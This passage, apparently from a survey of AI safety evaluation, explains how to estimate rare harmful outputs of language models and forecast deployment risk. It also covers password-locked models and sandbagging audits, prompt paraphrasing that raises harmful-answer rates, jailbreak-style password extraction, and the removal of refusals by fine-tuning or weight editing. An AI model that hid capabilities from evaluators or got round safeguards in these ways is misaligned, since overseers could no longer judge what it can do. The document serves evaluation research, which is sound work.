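The ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 if and only if this quantity tends to zero. If plain sampling has produced any harmful answers, an evaluator can calculate their probabilities under the proposal and check whether the quantity is small. It is 0.02 in the example without apologies, and 8 million for an apologizing answer that the proposal gives one time in a billion. So a single harmful answer from the target can reveal a flaw in a proposal that passes every internal test. The check cannot be used for requests on which plain sampling finds no harmful answers.

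Importance weights can also magnify judge errors. A steered model still refuses sometimes, and the target model gives refusals nearly all of its probability, so a refusal can have a weight above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal with a weight of 3 in a run of 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by 0.003, which is thirty times a tail mass of 10^-4. Somebody should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights. Nonsense from an oversteered model matters less, because the target model gives it so little probability that it barely affects the estimate.

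### How many samples are enough

The number of samples required depends on how far the proposal is from the ideal one. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, under conditions that often hold, it is roughly

n ≈ exp(KL(q*‖q)).

The estimate will probably be too low with far fewer samples than this and close to the truth with far more. The formula agrees with plain counting. In that case q is the target itself and the divergence is log(1/H), so the formula gives 1/H. In the worked example with a good proposal, the divergence is log 2. These figures give only the scale, and a precise estimate takes a multiple of them.

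Long answers are difficult because the required sample size grows exponentially with the divergence between the proposal and the ideal proposal. If the divergence averages 0.05 nats per token, it totals 10 nats over 200 tokens, and the required sample size is about 22,000. For 400 tokens, the required sample size is nearly 500 million.

Importance sampling can need far fewer samples when the proposal distribution is close to the ideal one. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the chance of getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 1.5 × 10^-17. As their proposal, they use a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Its divergence from the ideal is about 1.6, and about 500 batches of 100 tosses are enough for a relative error of 10%. (The figures in their preprint, a probability of around 10^-45 and a sample size of around 10^28, appear to be miscalculated.) A good proposal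 is harder to find for a language model than for a coin, because the model can produce a harmful answer in many ways, some of which may not occur to the evaluator.

Other measures of distance give different required sample sizes. The relative error is exactly √(χ²/n), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the ideal proposal from the actual one. Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that a sample size based on the variance is often much larger than necessary, because very rare, very large weights can dominate the variance. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, Sanz-Alonso (2016) derives minimum sample sizes from a family of such measures and finds that the KL and chi-squared divergences give sharper limits than two common symmetric ones.

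Beh and colleagues refine the KL result by showing that the proposal's own rate of harmful answers must be at least exp(−KL(q*‖q)), so harmful answers can't be rare under a proposal close to the ideal. But a proposal can produce many harmful answers and still give a bad estimate, because they may be the wrong ones. A high rate of harmful answers from a steered model is therefore not evidence that its importance weights are reliable. They also conjecture that a proposal that greatly reduces the samples needed for a rough estimate may approach a precise one more slowly than plain sampling. They base this on a simple case with bell-shaped distributions, where the best proposal has very heavy-tailed weights.

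In practice, an evaluator can't calculate the divergence, because it depends on the same unknown distribution of harmful answers as the tail mass. Estimating the divergence from the proposal's samples is likely to fail whenever the tail-mass estimate fails. The evaluator can instead plot the tail-mass estimate against the number of samples. If the estimate keeps jumping upward as samples with large weights come in, there aren't enough samples yet.

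### Markov chain sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid building a separate proposal model. They give each answer a numerical score φ(y) and sample from a tilted version of the target,

P_λ(y|x) = P(y|x) · exp(−λ φ(y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favors high scores. This has the same form as the optimum of penalized reward training, but the researchers sample from it without training anything.

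The sampling works by repeated editing. The program starts with an ordinary answer, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. If the new answer has a score of φ′ and the old one φ, the program keeps the new one with probability

min(1, exp(−λ(φ′ − φ))).

Otherwise it keeps the old one. Answers of unequal length need an extra factor. The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model that defines the target distribution also writes the new endings. After enough steps, the answers follow the tilted distribution. The researchers repeat this for a series of λ values, gradually increasing the tilt. They combine all the samples with a method from computational chemistry that works out the unknown Z values together and weights each answer accordingly.

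They tested it on TinyStories-8M, a model with only 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. As a stand-in for unwanted behavior, they used a readability formula that gives high scores to hard-to-read text. They compared the chains with 4.2 million ordinary samples, using about 400 million tokens for each method. The chains reached scores orders of magnitude too rare for ordinary sampling to measure, and their estimates in the tails had much smaller relative uncertainty.

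The estimates for the extreme tail are still rough. When the researchers doubled the length of the chains, some estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they consider these accurate only to an order of magnitude. Chains with strong tilting tended to get stuck on one extreme answer, because almost any edit made it less extreme. Many of the hardest texts to read were a syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model assigned fairly high probability once the repetition had started. The researchers discarded the first tenth of each chain and any λ value for which separate chains disagreed too much. They also checked that samples from neighboring λ values overlapped.

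The main obstacle for harmful answers is finding a suitable score. Dorman and colleagues warn that the method doesn't work with a judge that only labels answers safe or unsafe. With such a judge, a chain that starts from a refusal gets no signal about which edits bring it closer to harm, so it has to reach a harmful answer by luck, much as plain sampling does. They suggest a graded score instead, such as a count of words associated with unsafe text. But the repeated syllables show how a chain can raise a score without producing what the score is supposed to measure, and a word count would be easy to raise in the same way. The score can be imperfect, because the final estimate can still use the real judge, but it does have to lead the chain to harmful answers.

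The method also uses four hundred million tokens for one prompt, which is hundreds of times more than Angell and colleagues needed for their 1,000 answers per request, unless those answers were extremely long. Dorman and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this number, including having a smaller or fine-tuned model write the new endings.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A yes-or-no judge is less of an obstacle if the evaluator can learn which partial answers are likely to end in harm. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, an earlier work from researchers behind RePULSe, train a network to predict this. They call its prediction a twist function, ψ_t. The ideal twist is

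ψ_t(y_1…y_t) = Σ P(rest | x, y_1…y_t) J(x,y), summed over every way of finishing the answer,

which is the probability that the target, continuing from this point, ends up with a harmful answer. In the earlier example of a model with two openings, the ideal twist is 0 after the opening that always leads to a refusal and 0.2 after the one that leads to harm one time in five.

The method writes K answers side by side. At each step, it adds a token to each partial answer and gives it the weight

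w_t = [P(y_t | x, y_<t) / q(y_t | x, y_<t)] · (ψ_t / ψ_{t−1}),

which is high if the new token has made harm more likely. The method then resamples, copying partial answers with high weights and dropping those with low ones. At the last step, the judge's verdict replaces the twist. Multiplying together the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of the tail mass. This is unbiased even if the twists are poor, though poor twists make it noisy.

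The twists can also guide generation directly, by setting each token's probability proportional to P · ψ_t. With perfect twists, this samples from the ideal proposal q*.

The approach also offers something that ordinary importance sampling lacks, a limit from above as well as from below. Both limits apply to the logarithm of the tail mass:

E_q[log Ĥ] ≤ log H ≤ E_σ[log Ĥ].

The left side is the average of log Ĥ over normal runs, which lies below log H because the logarithm is concave. On the right, each run includes one genuine harmful answer from the target, which the method always keeps to the end. If the limits are −9.3 and −9.1, the tail mass is between about 9.1 × 10^-5 and 1.1 × 10^-4. Both limits are averages over runs, so an evaluator has to repeat the runs and allow for sampling error in each.

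The upper limit would expose the problem with the apologizing answers. These make up 80% of the harm, so a genuine harmful answer would usually be one of them, and its very large weight would push the upper limit far above the lower one. The gap would show that the estimate was untrustworthy, though it wouldn't reveal the true tail mass.

The upper limit requires an exact sample from the target's own distribution of harmful answers, so an answer from a steered model can't be used. The obvious way to get an exact sample is to sample from the target until a harmful answer appears. This takes about 10,000 tries if harmful answers have a total probability of 10^-4, and is infeasible at 10^-12. The two-sided limits are therefore most useful for checking a method on moderately rare outputs before relying on it for rarer ones.

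Zhao and colleagues tested the method on another small story-writing model, counting a story as toxic if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Finding an exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Ordinary importance sampling from the unaltered model generally found no toxic stories. Adding resampling with learned twists eventually brought the two limits close together. Using the twists to guide the writing achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling then made no noticeable difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from a good proposal, however the evaluator obtains it.

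They also compared ways of training a proposal, this time favoring stories in proportion to the classifier's probability of toxicity. A model trained with PPO, a common algorithm for reward training, had the lowest KL(q‖q*), at 0.98. But the required sample size depends on KL(q*‖q), on which PPO scored worse than the researchers' own method, 1.32 to 1.07. The difference was larger in a test of filling in missing text, where PPO scored 14.1 and the best method 4.9. PPO's objective penalizes a proposal for writing answers it shouldn't, but hardly penalizes it for leaving out answers it should include. An evaluator who trains a proposal by rewarding harmful answers may therefore get one that produces only a few kinds of harm.

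### Access

The methods differ in what they require from whoever controls the model.

| Method | Access to the target | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | Answers | Many samples |
| Importance sampling with a steered model | Weights | A proposal that covers the main kinds of harm |
| Markov chain sampling | Answers, continued from a chosen point | A graded score related to harm |
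| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | Trained twists, and an exact harmful sample for the upper limit |

Angell and colleagues think future versions of their method might need only token probabilities and the ability to supply the start of an answer. Dorman and colleagues say theirs already works through a standard interface, without access to the weights. That is true only if the interface lets the evaluator cut an answer short and have the model continue it, which some commercial services don't allow. On those services, an outside evaluator can only sample answers and count the harmful ones, which will usually miss outputs much rarer than one in a million.

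## From one request to a whole deployment

A deployed model answers a huge variety of requests, and few of them will match the wording an evaluator tested. Tail mass can vary enormously even between requests that mean nearly the same thing, so a precise estimate for one request is a poor guide to a whole deployment.

### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues measured this variation on 309 of the StrongREJECT requests. They had xAI's Grok-3 model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to get around refusals. They left out four requests related to biosecurity because Grok-3 refused to paraphrase them. They used importance sampling to estimate the tail mass of every paraphrase, and many of the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude from the estimate for the corresponding original request. The table gives their results for two requests, both about prejudice.

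| Model | Request A, original | Request A, highest of 25 | Request B, original | Request B, highest of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^-12 | 0.0015 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0014 | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 0.45 |

These gaps may be exaggerated, because the smallest estimates are unreliable and choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates favors overestimates. But Angell and colleagues also checked the result by sampling answers directly. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A user wouldn't know which paraphrase was the worst, so these figures overstate the effect of trying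 one random rewording, though not of trying all 25.

The paraphrases are imperfect, and one published example drops half of the original request. Still, swapping a few synonyms doesn't teach a model anything. If it often answers one wording and almost never answers another, the low rate is evidence of suppression rather than missing knowledge.

### Measuring the risk of a deployment

Suppose that a deployment consists of n requests with tail masses p_1 to p_n. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, define three measures of its risk:

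- Worst-request risk is the largest of the tail masses.
- Behavior frequency is the share of requests whose tail mass is above some threshold τ, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each request once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a tail mass of 10^-6, we should expect one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is

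1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%,

and over a week it is 99.9%. (Angell and colleagues use the same example in a footnote but put the daily chance at about 1. They approximate it by the expected number, which works only when that number is well below 1.)

The worst-request risk in this example is 10^-6. Suppose instead that one request in the million always gets a harmful answer and the others never do. The expected number of harmful outputs is still one, but the worst-request risk and the aggregate risk are both 1. A developer could fix this model by finding the one bad request, but that wouldn't work for the first model, where every request carries the same small risk. Jones and colleagues saw something like the first case in their data, where aggregate risk could be high even though no single request had a high tail mass.

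When all the tail masses are small, the aggregate risk over n requests is about 1 − exp(−n p̄), where p̄ is the average tail mass. An evaluator can estimate p̄ by sampling one answer to each of many random requests and finding the fraction that are harmful. But if a million sampled answers are all harmless, the rule of three implies only that p̄ is probably below 3 × 10^-6. A deployment of a billion requests could still produce 3,000 harmful outputs.

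The average may also depend on requests that are too rare to turn up in a test. If one request in 10,000 has a tail mass of 0.1 and the rest have almost none, p̄ is 10^-5. A test set of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones, and sampling more responses to each request wouldn't help.

### Forecasting the worst request

Angell and colleagues forecast worst-request risk directly from the tail masses in a test set. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a tail mass of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

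1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 1% of test requests exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will too. To test such forecasts, they split their 7,725 paraphrases at random, using 30% for evaluation and the other 70% as the deployment. The forecasts were reliable at several values of τ.

This was an easy test because, with 25 paraphrases of each request and a random split, nearly every request in the "deployment" also had paraphrases in the evaluation set. Splitting by request would have shown whether the forecast works for new requests. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst request in the evaluation set, because F equals 1 above that point. If one request in 5,000 exceeds τ, an evaluation set of about 2,300 requests has a 63% chance of containing no such request. The formula would then forecast a zero chance that any of 10,000 new requests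 exceeds τ, when the true chance is 86%.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the worst test request. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw m test requests from the same distribution as the deployment requests, and estimate the tail mass p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A tail mass of 10^-6 has a score of about −2.6, and a tail mass of 0.5 has a score of about 0.37.
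3. Rank the scores. About one request in m should score above the highest, two in m above the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores by least squares, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, the score that one request in n should exceed. This gives ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a. (The published formula has the wrong sign for b.)
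6. Convert back to a tail mass, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)). This is the forecast worst-request risk for n requests.

If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies log p by the same factor. For example, if one test request in 100 has a tail mass above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has a tail mass above 10^-4, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast for one request in 10,000 is therefore 10^-2.67, or about 0.002, and for one in 100,000 it is about 0.017. The same line gives the behavior frequency, since it predicts that about one request in 2.4 billion would have a tail mass above 0.5. To estimate aggregate risk, the researchers simulate a deployment by drawing tail masses from the test set and, for the rarest requests, from the line.

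Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends toward one of three families of distributions. One is the Gumbel family, for which log S becomes nearly linear at high scores. The theory doesn't show that a particular model's scores belong to this family, or that 1,000 requests are enough to reach the straight part. Jones and colleagues suggest a reason to expect the Gumbel family, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but they rely mainly on the fit to their data.

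### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 requests designed to elicit the answer. The researchers removed requests that already contained the key word of the answer. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models.

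The log-normal baseline used for comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

| Measure | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-request risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better than the bell curve on all three measures, probably because the bell curve mostly reflects ordinary requests. It also underestimated worst-request risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate can give a developer false confidence.

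An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets reduced the average error, from 2.0 with 100 requests to 1.3 with 1,000.

Another weakness is that most of these tests didn't measure tail mass. Sampling enough answers to hundreds of thousands of requests would have taken too much compute, so the researchers wrote one correct sentence per question and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of the sentence's key word, given the words before it. A harmful answer can take many other forms, so the probability of one sentence may be far below the tail mass. It may also rank the requests differently, and the forecast depends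 entirely on which ten rank highest.

In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The average error for worst-request risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployment request would be no worse than the worst test request. This is encouraging, but the deployments had at most 10,000 requests, and the tail masses were often too large for an error of several orders of magnitude to be possible. Counting answers that contain the key word is also a crude measure, since it would include a refusal that mentioned the word.

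Importance sampling could supply better tail masses for these forecasts, as both Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues point out, but its errors would carry over into the forecasts. If the proposal model misses the main kind of harmful answer to the riskiest requests, those requests may not be among the ten that determine the line.

### A later test on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the line on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast based on 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050.

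They trace the error to three sources. The first is noise in the top ten scores, which on average pushes the forecast up. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The second is curvature. The forecast will be too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they rise more slowly. The third is a kind of request too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in deployment. A different curve could correct for curvature, but no curve fitted to the test set can account for a kind of request that isn't in it.

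Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrate the last problem using a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text optimized to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually had none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. The forecast then missed the worst case because it was based only on milder prompts.

Their solution is to change the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned a small model to make its highest scores follow the line, which cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and greatly lowered the highest probability of a leak. But this trains the model on the quantity that the evaluator measures, and they warn that a model could lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They found no leaks in more than 8,000 longer replies from a trained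 model. The method also needs a large training set of deployment-like requests, so it is most useful to a developer who will make many forecasts of the same kind.

### The chance that a random input triggers an output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, take a different approach. They fix an output and ask how likely a random input is to produce it:

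Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from a distribution D,

where M(x) is the token that the model chooses by greedy decoding and t is the target token. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) contrasts this with methods like that of Angell and colleagues, in which the input is fixed and the output is random. With greedy decoding, every input has a tail mass of either 0 or 1, so Wu and Hilton are estimating a behavior frequency.

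They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight simple input distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal digits. For each distribution, they ran about four billion random inputs to find each token's true frequency, then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. (These frequencies are rough at the bottom of the range, where a token would appear only about four times in four billion inputs.) Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be much use.

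Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of outputs. The simpler one adjusts each position separately, favoring tokens that tend to raise the target's logit. The other runs a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise it together.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, without needing to find an input that triggers the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the gap should close. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final activations on 65,000 random inputs, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces about four billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would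 produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table shows each model's average loss.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
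|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. More samples improved quadratic logit decomposition only up to a point, which suggests that its independence assumption contributed to its error.

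Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if you treat the function's output as random. Extrapolation could also lead to new training methods. Using importance sampling to lower the estimated probability of a bad output essentially means finding inputs that cause it and training on them, which developers already do. An estimate based on activations might let them reduce the probability of failures they can't find examples of.

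Later work makes the ranking less clear. Many of the importance sampling estimates were exactly zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, and repeats the test with a loss that allows zeros. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

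Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If activations have a one-in-ten chance of passing each of eight thresholds after passing the one before, the probability of passing all eight is 10^-8. Their method had less overall bias than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. It generally did better when the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, and worse when the loss penalized underestimates much more. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a danger might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition, which errs on the high side.

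All of this concerns single tokens from tiny models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the behavior people worry about usually involves long outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that a method that uses no sampling can be more efficient than sampling for simple networks with random weights, but it doesn't show this for trained language models.

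### When users differ from the test requests

Every method in this section assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive. Angell and colleagues drew both groups of requests from the same set of paraphrases, Jones and colleagues from the same request-writing model, and Wu and Hilton from a formula. Real users may ask about other things, and attackers look for requests that an evaluator missed.

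A small group of requests can account for nearly all of the expected harm, as in the earlier example, where one request in 10,000 has a tail mass of 0.1. If those requests come from attackers and a new attack raises their tail mass to 0.8, the expected harm rises eightfold, even though nothing has changed for the other 99.99% of requests. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that however similar two distributions of scores are by some standard measures, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. When they drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

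One remedy is to test on real conversations, as OpenAI does in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The company takes past conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and counts the bad replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tested four GPT-5 models on about 1.3 million conversations and finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how people used the model. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts.

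That is good evidence about fairly common misbehavior, but it relies on counting. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that counting loses precision when events are rare enough. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had gone to one model and produced no harmful outputs, the true rate could still be about 2 in a million. The paper proposes estimating rare behavior under an explicitly defined distribution of prompts. This makes the estimate reproducible, but somebody still has to choose a distribution that resembles real use.

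Replayed conversations also contain only what people wrote to earlier models. An attacker who faces a new model can read its refusal, change the request and try again. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study this adaptation, and suggest continuing to update the forecast after release. The forecast would then include new kinds of request as they appeared, but some might already have produced harmful answers by then.

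## Testing for capabilities that sampling does not show

A model can refuse a request almost every time and still be able to answer it. Let g be the probability that the model attempts an answer and c the probability that an attempt is correct. If the judge counts only correct answers as harmful, the tail mass is

H = g × c.

Suppose two models each answer a harmful request once in a billion samples and otherwise refuse. The first model's answers are right 90% of the time and the second's are never right, so their tail masses are 9 × 10^-10 and zero. Only the first model has the capability, but a million samples from either would almost certainly all be refusals.

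To learn whether a model that refuses still has a harmful capability, an evaluator has to get the model to attempt an answer or test its knowledge with harmless questions on the same subject. Getting a model to try usually means changing it, which can mislead the evaluator because the change may fail to bring out an existing capability or may teach the model something new.

### Models with a known hidden skill

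If an evaluator changes a model and still gets no correct answers, either the model lacks the capability or the method failed to bring it out. To find out which methods work, researchers need models that they know have a hidden skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They "password-locked" a strong model by fine-tuning it to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The model seemed incompetent without the password, but they could use the password to confirm that it still had the skill.

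The researchers used passwords to lock models with about 7 billion parameters on programming problems, mathematics problems, explanations of faulty code and multiple-choice exam questions. They then trained the models on correct answers without using the password. For tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

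The quality of the examples mattered. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell well short of their real ability, however many examples they saw. This could be a problem for tests of very advanced capabilities, because there may be nobody who can write correct examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reward training, which requires someone to check answers but not to write them. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code explanation if the locked model's visible answers were already good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that hardly ever got the answer right. Reward training can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so its failure to recover a capability doesn't show that the capability is missing.

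A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. To test this, the researchers trained tiny models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, a toy task. Models locked throughout training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward, though the amount was still small. Refusal training also comes late in a model's development, so locks added by fine-tuning probably resemble it more closely in this respect.

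Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder test. (Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation.) One team prepared five models, two of which had locked skills, and another team had to work out which two. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' activations, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When the rules allowed further training, it got two right. Yet fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the locked skill in both models. (The team ran out of time to try this on one of them, and the researchers did it after the game.)

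Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, by contrast, didn't restore the locked skills. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most tests went down. The locked models had been giving a weaker model's wrong answers instead of refusing, and removing refusals can reveal only capabilities that the refusals were hiding.

### Taking the safeguards off

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) from the AI safety organization FAR.AI measured how much capability refusals hide in models of different sizes. They removed refusals from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models either by briefly training the models further or by editing their weights to eliminate the refusal direction.

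They measured knowledge, compliance and quality before and after. For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to dangerous ones. They counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so a refusal couldn't lower the score. For compliance, they gave the model harmful requests, including 283 about biology, and used an automated judge to assess the responses. For quality, they had another model grade answers to 100 trivia questions.

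The table gives the results for Llama on biology, with further training as the method of removal.

| Parameters | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 57% | 2% | 58% | 80% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 66% | 67% | 3% | 70% | 89% | 74% |
| 8 billion | 73% | 73% | 0% | 73% | 93% | 70% |
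| 70 billion | 82% | 82% | 18% | 78% | 97% | 84% |
| 405 billion | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% | 97% | 92% |

The further training made the answers worse, but editing the weights kept quality within two points of the original in the four models the researchers could edit this way. Compliance in those models rose to between 67% and 99%. The loss of quality therefore came from the method used to remove refusals and isn't evidence that the models lacked ability.

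Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying knowledge by compliance, a product like g × c. In the table, the smallest and largest models look almost equally safe with refusals in place, scoring about 0.01 and 0.03. Further training raises those scores to 0.33 and 0.68. The increase, which they call the safety gap, is roughly twice as large for the largest model as for the smallest.

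The product is only a rough measure of danger. Nearly half of its growth with model size comes from larger models complying more often after the same treatment, and the rest from greater knowledge. A model that knew nothing but always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing on four-option questions. The knowledge score also comes from different questions than the harmful requests, so it doesn't measure whether the answers to those requests were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering harmful questions than harmless ones.

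They conclude that Meta's safety measures mainly reduce compliance and leave dangerous capabilities intact. The comparison supports a slightly weaker claim, because both versions of each model had been through refusal training. If that training had destroyed some knowledge, and removing the refusals hadn't restored it, the scores would still match. Testing the models from before refusal training would settle this. The scores do show that a lot of relevant knowledge remains, since 85% is far above chance.

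A small safety gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe. The original Qwen models complied with between 20% and 75% of the biology requests, so the further training had less refusal to remove. In the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, it reduced compliance from 74% to 51%.

### What developers test

A company that keeps its weights private can make a version without refusals for internal and outside evaluators. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the testers had access to OpenAI's launch candidate and a "railfree" version of it. SecureBio says such models, also called "helpful-only", have no guardrails and don't show learned refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also separates capability from safeguards. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards adapted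 to what each can do.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of influence campaigns that shows why evaluators need both the fully trained and helpful-only versions of a model. The fully trained model refused to take part, and its refusal did not show whether it could have run a campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one autonomously. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 to evaluate it for influence campaigns.

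Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, available only to a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would learn little about what the underlying model can do in those fields.

A low score from a helpful-only version is much better evidence of inability than a refusal, though Taylor and colleagues' locked models show that a skill can be hidden in other ways. A high score is good evidence that the developer's training produced the capability, but it doesn't show that the capability survived refusal training, which the developer may have left out when making the helpful-only version. To check whether refusal training damaged the capability, an evaluator could compare the helpful-only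 and released versions on harmless questions that neither refuses, or measure how much training the released version needs to match the helpful-only version's score.

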